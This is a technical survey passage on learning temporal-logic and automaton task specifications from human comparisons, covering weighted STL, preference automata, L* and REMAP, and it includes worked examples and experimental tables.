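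The proof guarantees weighted STL's perfect score, so the test is mainly useful for evaluating the alternatives. It shows that a model trained only on safe behaviour can be worse than chance at recognizing unsafe behaviour. But any scoring method could match the guarantee by first checking each run against the formula and using the learned score only to rank the runs that pass. The advantage of weighted STL is that its single score already includes the rules, so a planner can maximize it directly.

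Participants found even 50 pairs tiring, according to the researchers. In the follow-up by Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues, the program chooses which questions to ask. It starts with a finite set of randomly sampled weights, all equally probable, and updates their probabilities after every answer using the Bradley–Terry model with weighted robustness as the score. Doubling the outermost weights doesn't change any ranking, but it doubles the differences between scores, so the model gives the higher-scoring trajectory a greater chance of being preferred. The researchers therefore rescale the weights to set how consistently they assume people choose the higher-scoring trajectory.

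They tested the method in an immersive driving simulator, with crosswalk and overtaking scenarios. On average, the learned formulas agreed with 94% of people's answers during training and 79% during validation, or 86% during validation when they counted only high-confidence results. As in the earlier study, participants compared only trajectories that satisfied the formula, so neither study shows what happens when real raters prefer trajectories that violate it.

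### Turning the search into a solvable program

In 2025, Karagulle and colleagues reformulated the problem so that a standard solver can find the best weights, given enough time. Random sampling and gradients can't guarantee this. The aim is still to maximize the number of correctly ordered pairs. If the data are rankings, the program converts each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of ten runs becomes 45 comparisons.

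The obstacle is that unknown weights multiply one another. Suppose a formula says that the robot must always have enough clearance and enough battery charge. At each second, the clearance margin has one weight from the "and" and another from the "always", so it contributes

(weight for that second) × (weight for clearance) × (clearance margin).

The margin is known, but both weights are unknown. Products of unknowns make the problem much harder to solve than a linear one.

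Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(weight for that second) + log(weight for clearance) + log(clearance margin).

If the program treats the logarithms of the weights as the unknowns, each term is linear in those unknowns, and the program can calculate the logarithm of the margin in advance. A larger number always has a larger logarithm, so every minimum and maximum still selects the same part and every pair of runs stays in the same order.

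Negative numbers have no logarithm, though, and even a successful run usually has some negative margins. For example, the robot in the navigation task is outside region C for most of its journey. The researchers therefore first apply structural pruning, which starts with the whole formula and removes every part whose robustness doesn't have the same sign as that of the expression containing it. It then does the same within each remaining part.

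Take the robot whose distances past the doorway of room A were −4, −2, 1 and −1 metres at seconds 0 to 3. Its weighted robustness for "eventually, x ≥ 0" is

max(−4w₀, −2w₁, 1w₂, −1w₃) = w₂.

None of the three negative terms can be the largest under positive weights, so the program can discard them and their weights. For "always, x ≥ 0", the minimum is one of the negative terms whatever the weights, so the program discards the positive one. The remaining terms are all negative, and the program can take the logarithms of their absolute values if it swaps minimum and maximum. Pruning thus makes the logarithms possible for any run with nonzero robustness and makes the problem smaller.

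The remaining problem is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, in this case 0 or 1. Some of these unknowns indicate which part determines each minimum or maximum, and others indicate whether each pair is in the right order. Solvers for such programs can prove that a solution is the best possible, but their running time can grow very quickly with the size of the problem.

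Karagulle and colleagues also apply the method to demonstrations, where the aim is to maximize the total robustness of the demonstrated runs. Their argument is less convincing there because taking logarithms preserves the order of individual scores but can change the order of their totals. For example, scores of 1 and 10 have a higher total than scores of 4 and 4, but their logarithms have a lower total.

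### The navigation and Formula 1 experiments

For the navigation task, the researchers generated ten trajectories from random weights, arranged them in five pairs and assigned a preference to each pair. They then made a second data set by reversing one preference and a third by reversing all five. The weights learned from each data set led to a different trajectory. The researchers take this as evidence that the method responds to small changes in preference. With so few comparisons, one mistaken answer can also change the robot's route.

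The Formula 1 experiment used race results instead of human judgments to learn weights that rank the cars at the Italian Grand Prix at Monza in their finishing order. The 2021, 2022 and 2024 races were the training data, and the 2025 race was the test. The formula has five parts, covering progress through the race, position at the start, the gap to the car in front, lap times and pit stops. Its thresholds are loose. For example, a car must start in the top 20, and its laps must take at most 150 seconds except when cars have to slow down for safety. The ranking therefore depends much more on the weighted margins than on which cars satisfy the formula.

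The solver started from the best of 10,000 random sets of weights and ran for up to four hours. For comparison, the researchers repeated random sampling 1,000 times, with 10,000 sets each time. They also tried a version of the formula without the lap-time part. The table gives the percentage of pairs ordered correctly. The figures for random sampling are averages.

| Formula and method | Finishers only, training | Finishers only, test | All cars, training | All cars, test |
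|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula, random sampling | 86.7 | 82.5 | 81.2 | 78.8 |
| Full formula, solver | 92.9 | 81.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| No lap times, random sampling | 86.7 | 82.5 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| No lap times, solver | 93.9 | 81.7 | 90.2 | 64.7 |

The solver always fitted the training races better than random sampling did, but it did better on the test race only once, when it used the full formula and included cars that didn't start or finish. With finishers only, random sampling did better on the test race by just one or two pairs. Without lap times, the solver's accuracy on all cars fell from 90.2% in training to 64.7% in the test. The researchers describe this as overfitting and suggest a stronger penalty on the weights or a more representative formula.

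Overfitting is a risk because the formula has many weights relative to the available comparisons. An "always" or "eventually" over a 53-lap race has a weight for every lap, so the full formula has more than 200 weights. Three races with 20 cars each provide at most 570 pairs, and many of those overlap heavily. For example, if car 1 beats car 2 and car 2 beats car 3, the result for cars 1 and 3 adds no information.

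The table also suggests that the solver didn't find the best weights for the full formula. If every car satisfies the lap-time requirement, a large enough weight on that requirement keeps it from ever determining the minimum. The full formula can then produce any ranking that the shorter one can, so its best training accuracy should be at least as high. But on all cars, the solver reached 85.3% with the full formula and 90.2% without lap times. The penalty on the weights, cars with missing or very slow laps, and the solver's time limit may each contribute to the gap. The researchers acknowledge that the time limit removes the guarantee of an optimal solution.

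They also used the weights to rank the parts of the formula by importance. Among finishers, starting position mattered most, followed by lap times. When they included all the cars, lap times mattered most, followed by progress through the race. They suggest that these rankings could help teams plan their races, but describe the experiment as a proof of concept. They didn't report how well starting position alone would have predicted the results, so it isn't clear how much the rest of the formula added.

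### Which rankings can a formula produce?

All these methods assume that some choice of weights can express what the person wants. In 2026, Karagulle and colleagues defined two terms to examine this assumption. A formula is rank-realizable on a set of trajectories if changing its weights can produce every possible ranking of them without ties. There are 2 such rankings for two trajectories, 24 for four and about 479 million for twelve. A formula's rank-capacity is the size of the largest set on which it is rank-realizable.

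Because weights preserve the sign of robustness, they cannot rank a violating run above a satisfying one. If three runs satisfy the formula and two violate it, weights can produce at most 3! × 2! = 12 of the 120 rankings of all five. Runs with a robustness of exactly zero always tie. The remaining question is how freely weights can reorder runs that all satisfy the formula or all violate it.

The paper's main example is the formula "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0", with the score min(w₁x, w₂y). Let x be a run's clearance margin and y its time margin, both in suitable units. The example has four runs:

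| Run | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very cautious) | 8 | 1/8 |
| 2 (fairly cautious) | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 (fairly quick) | 1/2 | 2 |
| 4 (very quick) | 1/8 | 8 |

Only the ratio w₂/w₁ affects the ranking. When it is above 16, the ranking is 1, 2, 3, 4. When it is between 4 and 16, runs 1 and 2 change places. Lowering it further causes more swaps, until the ranking is 4, 3, 2, 1 for ratios below 1/16. Each pair of runs swaps at most once, and four runs form six pairs, so there are at most six swaps and seven rankings.

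Karagulle and colleagues report that the formula produces seven of the 24 possible rankings, but the exact values in the table give only six. Runs 2 and 3 swap places when the ratio is 1, and so do runs 1 and 4, so the ranking changes directly from 2, 3, 1, 4 to 3, 2, 4, 1. Changing run 1's time margin from 1/8 to 1/4 separates the two swaps and gives seven rankings. In both cases, the formula cannot produce most of the 24 rankings.

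One of the missing rankings is 1, 4, 2, 3, which would suit someone who likes a very cautious run or a very quick one but dislikes compromises. No ratio produces it, because putting run 1 above run 2 requires a ratio above 16 and putting run 4 above run 3 requires a ratio below 1/16.

Writing the same formula twice and joining the copies with "or" solves the problem. The new formula accepts exactly the same runs, but each copy has its own weights. Let the first copy be min(6.4x, 0.3y) and the second be min(0.35x, 7.2y). The score is the larger of the two:

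| Run | First copy | Second copy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.8 |

This gives the ranking 1, 4, 2, 3. Each run's score depends on a different one of the four numbers 6.4, 0.3, 0.35 and 7.2, so small changes to these numbers can change the scores independently. With suitable weights, the doubled formula can produce any of the 24 rankings. Joining the copies with "and" doesn't help, because the smallest of several multiples of x and y is still the smaller of one multiple of x and one multiple of y.

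### What a failed test means

Checking every ranking separately is impractical for more than a few trajectories, so Karagulle and colleagues test for the independence that makes the doubled formula work. They use another mixed-integer linear program to search for weights that give every trajectory a score of exactly 1, with each score coming from a single basic inequality at a single time point, and no two trajectories relying on the same one. If such weights exist, small adjustments can put the tied trajectories in any order. Because some weights affect several inequalities, the program again uses pruning and logarithms to account for their products.

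The researchers applied the test to twelve trajectories that all satisfied the navigation task, and it failed. They consider this unsurprising because several of the trajectories were very similar, and near-identical runs are hard to put in every possible order.

The failure doesn't prove that any ranking is impossible. The test checks a sufficient condition for rank-realizability, so a formula that fails it might still produce every ranking. Even if the formula can't produce all 479 million rankings, it may produce the one a particular person wants. To find out, an engineer can give that ranking's 66 pairs to the 2025 program. If the solver finds weights that order every pair correctly, the ranking is possible. If it proves that no weights can do so, the ranking is impossible with that formula. If it runs out of time first, the question stays open. The researchers note that repeating this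 for every ranking would give a complete answer but would take far too long.

To estimate rank-capacity, they let the program choose the trajectories as well as the weights. The navigation formula has a capacity of at least 45, the largest number for which the solver returned an answer within an hour. But the program could choose trajectories that no robot could follow, such as one that jumps across the room from one second to the next. The capacity for trajectories a real robot can follow may be lower, so a formula with a capacity of 45 or more can still be unable to produce some ranking of twelve realistic runs.

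The structure of a formula matters more than its number of weights. For "x ≥ 0 or y ≥ 0", joining two copies with "or" left the lower bound on capacity at 2, whereas joining four copies with only "and" raised it to 8. Eight copies joined partly by "and" and partly by "or" reached only 6. Longer time intervals also raised the bound. For "always (x ≥ 0 or y ≥ 0)", it rose from 2 to 6 as the interval grew from two time points to four. Each bound came from a solver with a one-hour limit, and the researchers don't yet have a general rule for predicting which changes will increase capacity.

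An engineer who finds that a formula can't express someone's preferences could therefore rewrite it in an equivalent form, without weakening any requirement. However, if the new form is flexible enough to produce every ranking of twelve runs, it can fit even a random ranking, so a perfect fit to those runs isn't evidence that it captures the person's priorities. The engineer can only check that by testing the formula's predictions on other runs.

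## If the task is unknown, how can an automaton be learned from recorded comparisons?

Learning weights requires an existing formula. When there is none, Rahmani and Fu learn the whole task, as a preference automaton, from a fixed set of comparisons between traces.

### The garden as a preference automaton

A preference automaton has partially ordered ranks on its states in place of accepting states. To compare two traces, a program runs both through the automaton and looks at the ranks of the states where they end:

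- If the ranks are the same, the traces are equally good.
- If the first trace's rank is higher, the first trace is better.
- If the second trace's rank is higher, the second trace is better.
- If neither rank is above the other, the traces are incomparable.

The bee robot's supervisor distinguishes four outcomes. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024), in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, wrote each one as an LTLf formula, using t, d and o for pollinating tulips, daisies and orchids. The best outcome, tulips first and then at least one other kind, is

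(not d and not o) until (t and next eventually (d or o)).

Their program runs one automaton per formula in parallel and ranks each combined state by the most preferred formulas that hold there. The resulting preference automaton has six states and four ranks:

| Current state | Next on t | Next on d | Next on o | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Only tulips | Only daisies | Only orchids | Worst |
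| Only daisies | Mixed | Only daisies | Mixed | Worst |
| Only orchids | Mixed | Mixed | Only orchids | Worst |
| Only tulips | Only tulips | Tulips, then others | Tulips, then others | Middle, tulips |
| Mixed (tulips not first) | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Middle, mixed |
| Tulips, then others | Tulips, then others | Tulips, then others | Tulips, then others | Best |

The two middle ranks are incomparable, which a single score can't represent. Giving them equal scores leads to judgments the supervisor never made. Suppose the supervisor prefers two visits to the tulips over one, and considers neither comparable with the mixed outcome. If one visit and the mixed outcome have equal scores, two visits must score higher than the mixed outcome.

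Two scores per outcome are enough to represent the preferences in the garden example. The best outcome gets (1, 1), the mixed outcome (1, 0), tulips only (0, 1), and the worst outcome (0, 0). One outcome is at least as good as another only if both its scores are at least as high, so the mixed outcome and tulips only are incomparable. Rahmani and colleagues cite a theorem that every partial order on a finite set can be represented by giving each element a list of scores, and they use it to plan the robot's behaviour.

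### Why the smallest automaton is hard to find

Many automata agree with any given set of comparisons, and Rahmani and Fu would ideally find the one with the fewest states. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide a closely related question, whether any preference automaton with at most a given number k of states is consistent with the comparisons.

A problem is NP-complete if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly (in polynomial time) and the problem is at least as hard as every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Checking is quick here because a program only has to run each trace through the proposed automaton and compare the ranks with the recorded verdicts.

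To show that finding a solution is hard, Rahmani and Fu start from an older NP-complete problem, that of deciding whether an ordinary automaton with at most k states can accept every trace on one list and reject every trace on another. They turn the two lists into comparisons by treating traces on the same list as tied and each trace to accept as better than each trace to reject. Two lists of ten traces each give 190 pairs.

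Any solution to one problem then gives a solution to the other with the same number of states. An ordinary automaton that sorts the lists correctly becomes a preference automaton if its accepting states get a high rank and its other states a low one. Conversely, a consistent preference automaton must give one rank to all the traces to accept and a different rank to all the traces to reject. Making only the states with the first of these ranks accepting solves the older problem. A fast method for comparisons would therefore also be a fast method for the older problem, and none exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

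The difficulty remains even with a small alphabet such as the bell task's. Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2022) proved in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* that the older problem is NP-complete even with two letters. Researchers had long believed this, but Lingg and colleagues found mistakes in the published proofs. Those proofs adapted a 1978 result by Gold about machines that produce an output on each transition, which can need fewer states than the automata used today.

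Accepting an automaton that is only roughly the smallest does not help either. *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* (2014) shows that finding an automaton guaranteed to be within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest size is NP-hard, where n is the size of the data and ε is any positive constant. When ε is small, this factor grows almost in proportion to the size of the data.

These results concern the worst case. For a five-state task with two letters, a computer can try all of the about ten million possible transition tables. But the garden automaton has six states and three letters, which allows about 100 trillion tables.

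### Merging the states of a prefix tree

Rahmani and Fu's algorithm avoids this search by starting with a large automaton that fits the data and shrinking it. They adapted it from RPNI, a method that Oncina and García published in 1992 for learning ordinary automata. *Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces* (Giantamidis and Tripakis, 2016) had already applied a similar approach to Moore machines, automata that give an output in each state. A preference automaton is a Moore machine whose outputs are ranks. Giantamidis and Tripakis's data include the outputs, but Rahmani and Fu have to infer the ranks from comparisons.

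The algorithm has four steps:

1. Put traces in the same group if a chain of recorded ties connects them. Each group becomes a rank.
2. Put one rank above another if the person strictly preferred a trace in the first group to a trace in the second. Add any relations that follow by transitivity.
3. Build a prefix tree, which has a state for every recorded trace and every beginning of one. States for recorded traces have ranks, and the others don't yet.
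4. Go through the states from shortest to longest, in alphabetical order within each length, and try to merge each one with each earlier state. Keep the first merge that works.

Merging two states can force other merges. If the same letter leads from the merged state to two different states, those two must also merge, which can force further merges. If any of these would combine states with different ranks, the algorithm cancels the first merge and all the merges it forced, then tries the next possible merge.

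Suppose a person has compared only the four direct runs in the bell task. The traces "a, a" and "b, b" are tied, and both are better than "a, b" and "b, a", which are also tied. There are therefore two ranks, high and low. The prefix tree has seven states: the start, "a", "b" and the four complete traces. The algorithm then does the following:

| State | Attempted merge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "a" | With the start | Accepted. "a, a" has to join the start, which makes its rank high, and "b" has to join "a, b", which makes its rank low. |
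| "b" | With the start | Rejected, because the ranks differ. |
| "b, a" | With the start | Rejected, because the ranks differ. |
| "b, a" | With "b" | Accepted, because both ranks are low. |
| "b, b" | With the start | Accepted, because both ranks are high. |

The final automaton has two states. The letter a leaves the state unchanged and the letter b switches it, so a trace has the high rank exactly when it contains an even number of b's.

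### Why the smallest model can be wrong

This automaton fits every comparison, and no smaller one could, because an automaton with a single state would rank all traces equally. But it does not represent the task of returning to the room that called. It ranks four of the eight traces with a call and two visits wrongly. For example, "a, b, b" has the high rank although the robot ends in the wrong room, and "a, b, a" has the low rank although the robot succeeds. It also ranks half of all longer traces wrongly, because the letters between the first and the last contain an even number of b's as often as an odd number.

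Comparing "a, b, a" with "a, b" exposes the mistake. Each contains one b, so the automaton ties them, but the person prefers "a, b, a". If the person also says that "a, b, a" is as good as "a, a", the algorithm can add it to the high rank and start again. It still doesn't find the bell task. It returns the only other two-state automaton that fits the direct runs, in which a trace has the high rank if it contains an even number of a's. A similar comparison between "b, a, b" and "b, a" rules that one out, and the algorithm then returns an automaton with three states:

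| Judgments | Automaton returned | Wrong on three-letter traces |
|---|---|---|
| The four direct runs | Even number of b's (2 states) | 4 of 8 |
| Also "a, b, a", as good as "a, a" | Even number of a's (2 states) | 4 of 8 |
| Also "b, a, b", as good as "a, a" | Task restarts after each success (3 states) | 2 of 8 |

The three-state automaton is much closer to the intended task. It stores the call and allows detours, but once the robot reaches the right room, the automaton treats the next letter as a new call. It therefore gives "a, a, a" the low rank, although the robot ends where it should.

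Some preference for small models is unavoidable. The original prefix tree also fits all the data, but it gives no verdict on any trace outside them. The trouble is that what counts as small depends on how the learner represents tasks. Keeping track of whether a count is odd or even takes only two states in an automaton, whereas LTLf can't express it at all. A learner that searched for short LTLf formulas would never return "an even number of b's". From the same four runs it might instead return

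(a and next a) or (b and next b),

which requires the first visit to be to the right room and ignores everything after that. This is wrong as well, and the comparison between "a, b, a" and "a, b" rules it out too. Direct runs contain no evidence about detours, so any learner trained only on them has to guess, and its guess depends on which rules are short in its own language.

Sometimes the correct automaton does count. In the example Rahmani and Fu use to explain their algorithm, the true automaton tracks whether the numbers of a's and b's are odd or even, and the algorithm recovers it. An engineer who doesn't know the task can't tell from an automaton's size whether it is right. It is safer to include runs of different lengths, with detours and repeated visits, and to set aside some comparisons for testing.

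### When the comparisons are sufficient

Rahmani and Fu call a data set characteristic if it has enough information for their algorithm to recover the true automaton (in its smallest form). It must meet four conditions:

- The recorded traces and their beginnings cover every transition of the true automaton.
- Whenever the algorithm might wrongly merge two states, the data show that they differ. That is, some continuation leads from the two states to recorded traces that are not equally good.
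- At least one recorded trace ends in each state.
- For any two recorded traces, the comparisons are enough to deduce whether they are tied or one is better. If neither follows, the traces must really be incomparable.

The traces "a" and "b" in the bell task illustrate the second condition. They have the same rank because the robot hasn't gone anywhere in either. Adding a visit to A gives "a, a" and "b, a", which are not equally good, so the data must contain both longer traces and a way to deduce that "a, a" is better.

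One characteristic data set for the five-state bell automaton contains 17 traces of at most four letters, including the empty trace, in which no bell has rung. Sixteen comparisons are enough to relate them all. Fifteen ties connect the eight high-ranked traces to one another and the nine low-ranked traces to one another, and one strict preference places the high-ranked group above the low-ranked group.

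Given characteristic data, the algorithm always recovers the true automaton. Its running time is at most proportional to m³|Σ|² + |S|³, where m is the total length of the traces, |Σ| is the number of letters and |S| is the number of comparisons. This is consistent with the NP-completeness result, which applies to arbitrary data.

An engineer who doesn't already know the task can't check the guarantee's four conditions, because they all refer to the true automaton. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) similarly studies which trajectories are sufficient to infer a reward machine when the learner sees only an agent's states and policy, without rewards or event labels. Removing the labels would also mean the designer doesn't have to choose the alphabet, which Rahmani and Fu's method still requires.

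The fourth condition also makes the algorithm sensitive to missing comparisons. If no chain of ties connects two traces, the algorithm gives them different ranks, and if no strict preferences connect those ranks, it treats the ranks as incomparable. It can't tell whether a person declined to rank two outcomes or was never asked to.

As a result, adding a correct judgment can make the learned automaton worse. Suppose someone adds "a, b, a, b" to the 17 bell traces and records only that it is worse than "a, a". In the true automaton it is tied with "a, b", but the data don't imply this. The algorithm therefore creates a third rank for the new trace and no longer recovers the bell task. Adding a comparison that ties the new trace to "a, b" would fix the problem.

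### The robot experiment

Rahmani and Fu used the garden task to test how often randomly chosen data are sufficient. They generated each trace one letter at a time, with a 25% chance of adding each of the three letters and a 25% chance of stopping, so the average length was three. They compared every trace with either a third or half of the others, using the true automaton to determine the result of each comparison. For each number of traces, they made ten data sets. The table shows how many of the ten were characteristic, and for how many the algorithm recovered the true automaton exactly.

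| Traces | Characteristic (a third compared) | Recovered (a third compared) | Characteristic (half compared) | Recovered (half compared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 200 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 300 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 400 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 500 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 600 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 700 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The algorithm succeeded on every characteristic data set, as the proof guarantees, and on a few others. The largest data sets took under a minute to process. More comparisons between the same traces helped a great deal. With 400 traces, comparing each trace with half of the others instead of a third raised the success rate from 40% to 100%.

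When each trace was compared with a third of the others, every non-characteristic data set of 300 or more traces failed only the fourth condition. The rank for tulips only is a likely cause, because it contains just one trace of each length ("t", "t, t", "t, t, t" and so on). A random data set has few of these traces, so one of them can easily have no recorded tie to the rest. More traces also mean more ties to establish, which may be why the algorithm did worse with 300 traces than with 200, but ten data sets per row are too few to be sure.

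The experiment counts only exact recoveries. An automaton that misranks one unusual kind of run counts as a failure, just like one that is wrong about half of all runs, so the table doesn't show how bad the failures were.

Collecting this many judgments from real people would be difficult. Comparing each of 200 traces with half of the others takes at least 10,000 judgments, or about 11 hours at four seconds each. Most of these judgments are redundant, because if the 200 traces cover all four ranks, 196 ties and four strict preferences are enough to relate them all. As future work, Rahmani and Fu propose a program that chooses its own questions, which might bring the number closer to 200. Their current algorithm must also start from scratch whenever someone adds a comparison.

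The simulated verdicts were never wrong, either. A single mistaken tie between a good trace and a bad one would merge their groups and erase the difference between them. Learners can be designed to tolerate errors. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), for instance, lets a reward machine contradict an unreliable example for a penalty. However, the unreliable information there is the record of events, not a person's judgment.

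### Weighted automata and real raters

In *Human Feedback Guided Reinforcement Learning for Unknown Temporal Tasks*, Smith and Wang use a limited number of comparisons from real people to build a weighted finite automaton, which gives each trace a number instead of a rank. They presented the work in July 2025 at ICML's *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)*. *WFA-IRL* (2021) learned automata of this kind from demonstrations.

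A weighted automaton can be in several states at once, with a different weight on each. It starts with a list of weights α, one per state. Each letter x has a matrix M(x) that moves weight between the states and can increase or reduce it. A final list β says how much the weight on each state counts at the end. The value of a trace x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is

α M(x₁) M(x₂) … M(xₙ) β.

An ordinary deterministic automaton is the special case in which all the weight is on one state and every letter moves that weight without changing it. The five-state bell automaton becomes a weighted one if the idle state starts with a weight of 1, the call moves that weight without loss, and each later letter moves it as before but multiplies it by 0.9. Only weight on the two "there" states counts at the end. The trace "a, a" then has a value of 0.9, "a, b, a" has 0.81 and "a, b" has 0.

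These values express a preference for succeeding with as few visits as possible. No preference automaton can express this preference, because each number of visits would need its own rank and the automaton has only finitely many states. A weighted automaton, however, can't leave the bee robot's middle outcomes incomparable, since it gives every trace a single number.

Smith and Wang use their automaton to track an agent's progress through a task and to guide reinforcement learning. They report a case study in Minigrid, a collection of simple simulated grid worlds, in which agents learned temporally structured tasks they otherwise wouldn't have. This is evidence that an automaton built from human comparisons can help train agents, but weaker evidence that it captures what people want, because an agent can learn to complete a task even if the automaton misranks many runs the agent never produces.

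## How many questions are needed when the learner chooses them?

Rahmani and Fu's algorithm can use only recorded comparisons, so if none of them includes a detour, it has to guess about detours. A learner that chooses its own questions can ask about the traces that matter. The number it needs depends largely on which kinds of questions the teacher (the person or program that answers) can handle.

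### Angluin's L\*

The standard method is L\*, which Angluin (1987) introduced in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*. It uses two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a trace is acceptable. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete automaton and asks whether it is right. If it isn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a trace that the automaton classifies wrongly.

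L\* keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row is the beginning of a trace, each column is an ending, and each entry records whether the two together make an acceptable trace. Rows with identical entries count as the same state until an answer separates them. Before L\* can build an automaton, the table must meet two conditions:

- Closed: adding one letter to any state's row gives a row that matches an existing state, so every transition has somewhere to go.
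- Consistent: if two rows match, they still match after the same extra letter.

L\* adds a row when the table isn't closed and a column when it isn't consistent. On the bell task, it can proceed as follows:

1. It asks about the empty trace, "a" and "b". None is acceptable, so one state is enough, and the first automaton rejects everything. The teacher returns the counterexample "a, a".
2. L\* adds rows for "a" and "a, a". The empty trace and "a" have matching rows, but adding another a to each gives "a", which is unacceptable, and "a, a", which is acceptable. L\* therefore adds the ending a as a column. The new automaton has three states and ignores every b before the first a. The teacher returns "b, b".
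3. L\* adds rows for "b" and "b, b", finds another inconsistency and adds the ending b. The table now has five different rows, and the teacher confirms that the automaton is right.

This is the final table, with one row for each state:

| Trace so far | Stop here | Then a | Then b | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | No | No | No | Idle |
| a | No | Yes | No | Called from A, not there |
| a, a | Yes | Yes | No | Called from A, there |
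| b | No | No | Yes | Called from B, not there |
| b, b | Yes | No | Yes | Called from B, there |

L\* needs the labels of 23 different traces, including the one-letter extensions used to find the transitions, along with three equivalence queries. The recorded data set in the previous section needed only 17 traces, but choosing them required already knowing the automaton. L\* also queries detours such as "a, b, a" without prior information that detours matter.

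The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* gives general limits for a version of L\* that uses binary search to find where a counterexample exposes the mistake. If the smallest correct automaton has m states, the alphabet has |Σ| letters and the longest counterexample has n letters, the learner needs at most m equivalence queries and

m²(1 + |Σ|) + m log₂ n

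membership queries. There are at most m equivalence queries because each counterexample reveals a new state. For the bell task with two-letter counterexamples, the limits are five equivalence queries and 80 membership queries.

L\* needs both kinds of question. Membership queries alone can never identify the right task, because infinitely many tasks fit any finite set of labels (University of Warsaw lecture notes). Equivalence queries alone could identify it, because the learner could propose every automaton in turn. But *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples* cites a proof that no method limited to equivalence queries can learn all such tasks in polynomial time.

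### Filling the table with unknowns

If the teacher can only compare traces, L\* has nothing to write in its table. Knowing that "a, a" is better than "a" doesn't establish whether either is acceptable. REMAP, the algorithm that Hsiung and colleagues developed, fills the table with unknowns instead:

1. It gives each new entry its own variable.
2. It sorts the traces from worst to best, using the teacher's comparisons. Each answer adds a constraint, such as x = y or x < y.
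3. It replaces all variables that must be equal with a single symbol. Hsiung and colleagues call this unification.
4. It adds rows and columns until the table is closed and consistent. L\*'s tests still work because they depend only on whether entries are the same.
5. A constraint solver gives each symbol a value from a known list of possible outputs, which turns the table into an automaton.
6. It asks an equivalence query. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher supplies a counterexample and its correct value.

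The empty trace, "a" and "b" are tied in the bell task, so they share a symbol x. The possible outputs are 0 and 1, and nothing yet indicates which one x is. If the solver picks 0, the teacher can return "a, a" with the value 1, as in the L\* run. The comparisons then show that "a, a" is better than "a", so x must be 0. If the solver picks 1, the teacher can return "a" with the value 0, and REMAP has used one extra equivalence query to learn that x is 0.

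The correct values matter more when there are many outputs. Rens and colleagues' treasure hunt has the outputs 0, 10, 70, 95 and 180. If the table contains only three levels, there are ten ways to assign values to them in the right order, and comparing those levels can't show which assignment is correct. REMAP gets a number with each counterexample, so it isn't a method for a teacher who can only compare.

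Hsiung and colleagues proved that REMAP finds the smallest correct automaton if the teacher's answers are consistent. Every counterexample either reveals a new state or fixes a value, so learning an automaton with n states and k possible outputs takes at most n + k − 1 equivalence queries, or six for the bell task. For a fixed alphabet and list of outputs, the number of comparisons grows no faster than mn² ln(mn²), where m is the length of the longest counterexample.

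REMAP was tested on 14 reward machines from two simulated grid worlds. In the four OfficeWorld tasks, an agent runs errands such as collecting coffee and mail and delivering them to a particular room. In the ten Craft World tasks, it gathers materials and makes objects in a set order. With exact equivalence queries, REMAP found the correct machine every time, as the proof guarantees.

In these experiments, REMAP made about 0.21 N ln N comparisons for a table of N traces, whereas L\* would need N labels. That is about 1,460 comparisons for 1,000 traces and about 19,500 for 10,000. At these sizes, REMAP therefore needs one and a half to two times as many answers as L\*. The formula can't hold for small tables, because relating N traces takes at least N − 1 comparisons. For the 23 traces in the bell example, it gives 15 comparisons, but at least 22 are needed.

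The teacher was a program that knew the true reward machine. Its preferences had to rank every pair of traces, so REMAP couldn't learn the bee robot's task, in which two outcomes are incomparable. Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent answers to future work. Sorting saves questions by relying on transitivity, so the questions that remain seldom reveal an earlier mistake.

### When a comparison tells more than a label

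*Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a person never prefers an unacceptable trace to an acceptable one, and that tied traces are either both acceptable or both unacceptable. Under these assumptions, a comparison can provide information about whether traces are acceptable. Incomparable traces can each be acceptable or unacceptable.

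Suppose the learner is considering many possible tasks, and they are evenly divided over two traces, x and y. A quarter accept both, a quarter accept neither, a quarter accept only x and a quarter accept only y. The possible answers then have the following effects:

| Answer | Tasks ruled out | Share |
|---|---|---|
| x is acceptable | Those that reject x | 1/2 |
| x is better than y | Those that accept only y | 1/4 |
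| x and y are tied | Those that accept exactly one | 1/2 |
| x and y are incomparable | None | 0 |

When the goal is only to separate acceptable traces from unacceptable ones, a strict preference usually reveals less than a label, but a tie can reveal more. For example, one of the two wrong automata that fitted all the direct bell runs accepts traces with an even number of a's, and the other accepts traces with an even number of b's. Labelling "a, b, a" as acceptable rules out only the automaton that counts b's, and labelling "b, a, b" as acceptable rules out only the one that counts a's. If the person says these two traces are equally good, that single answer rules out both automata, because each accepts only one of the traces.

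Comparisons can also rank traces that share a label, such as staying put and going to the wrong room.

A learner can also combine labels and comparisons. If every pair is comparable, it can sort 1,000 traces by comparisons and then use binary search, with only ten labels, to find the point where they become acceptable. Shah and colleagues give this as a case in which ignoring comparisons would waste labels, though the sorting itself would take many comparisons.

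### Choosing between labels and comparisons

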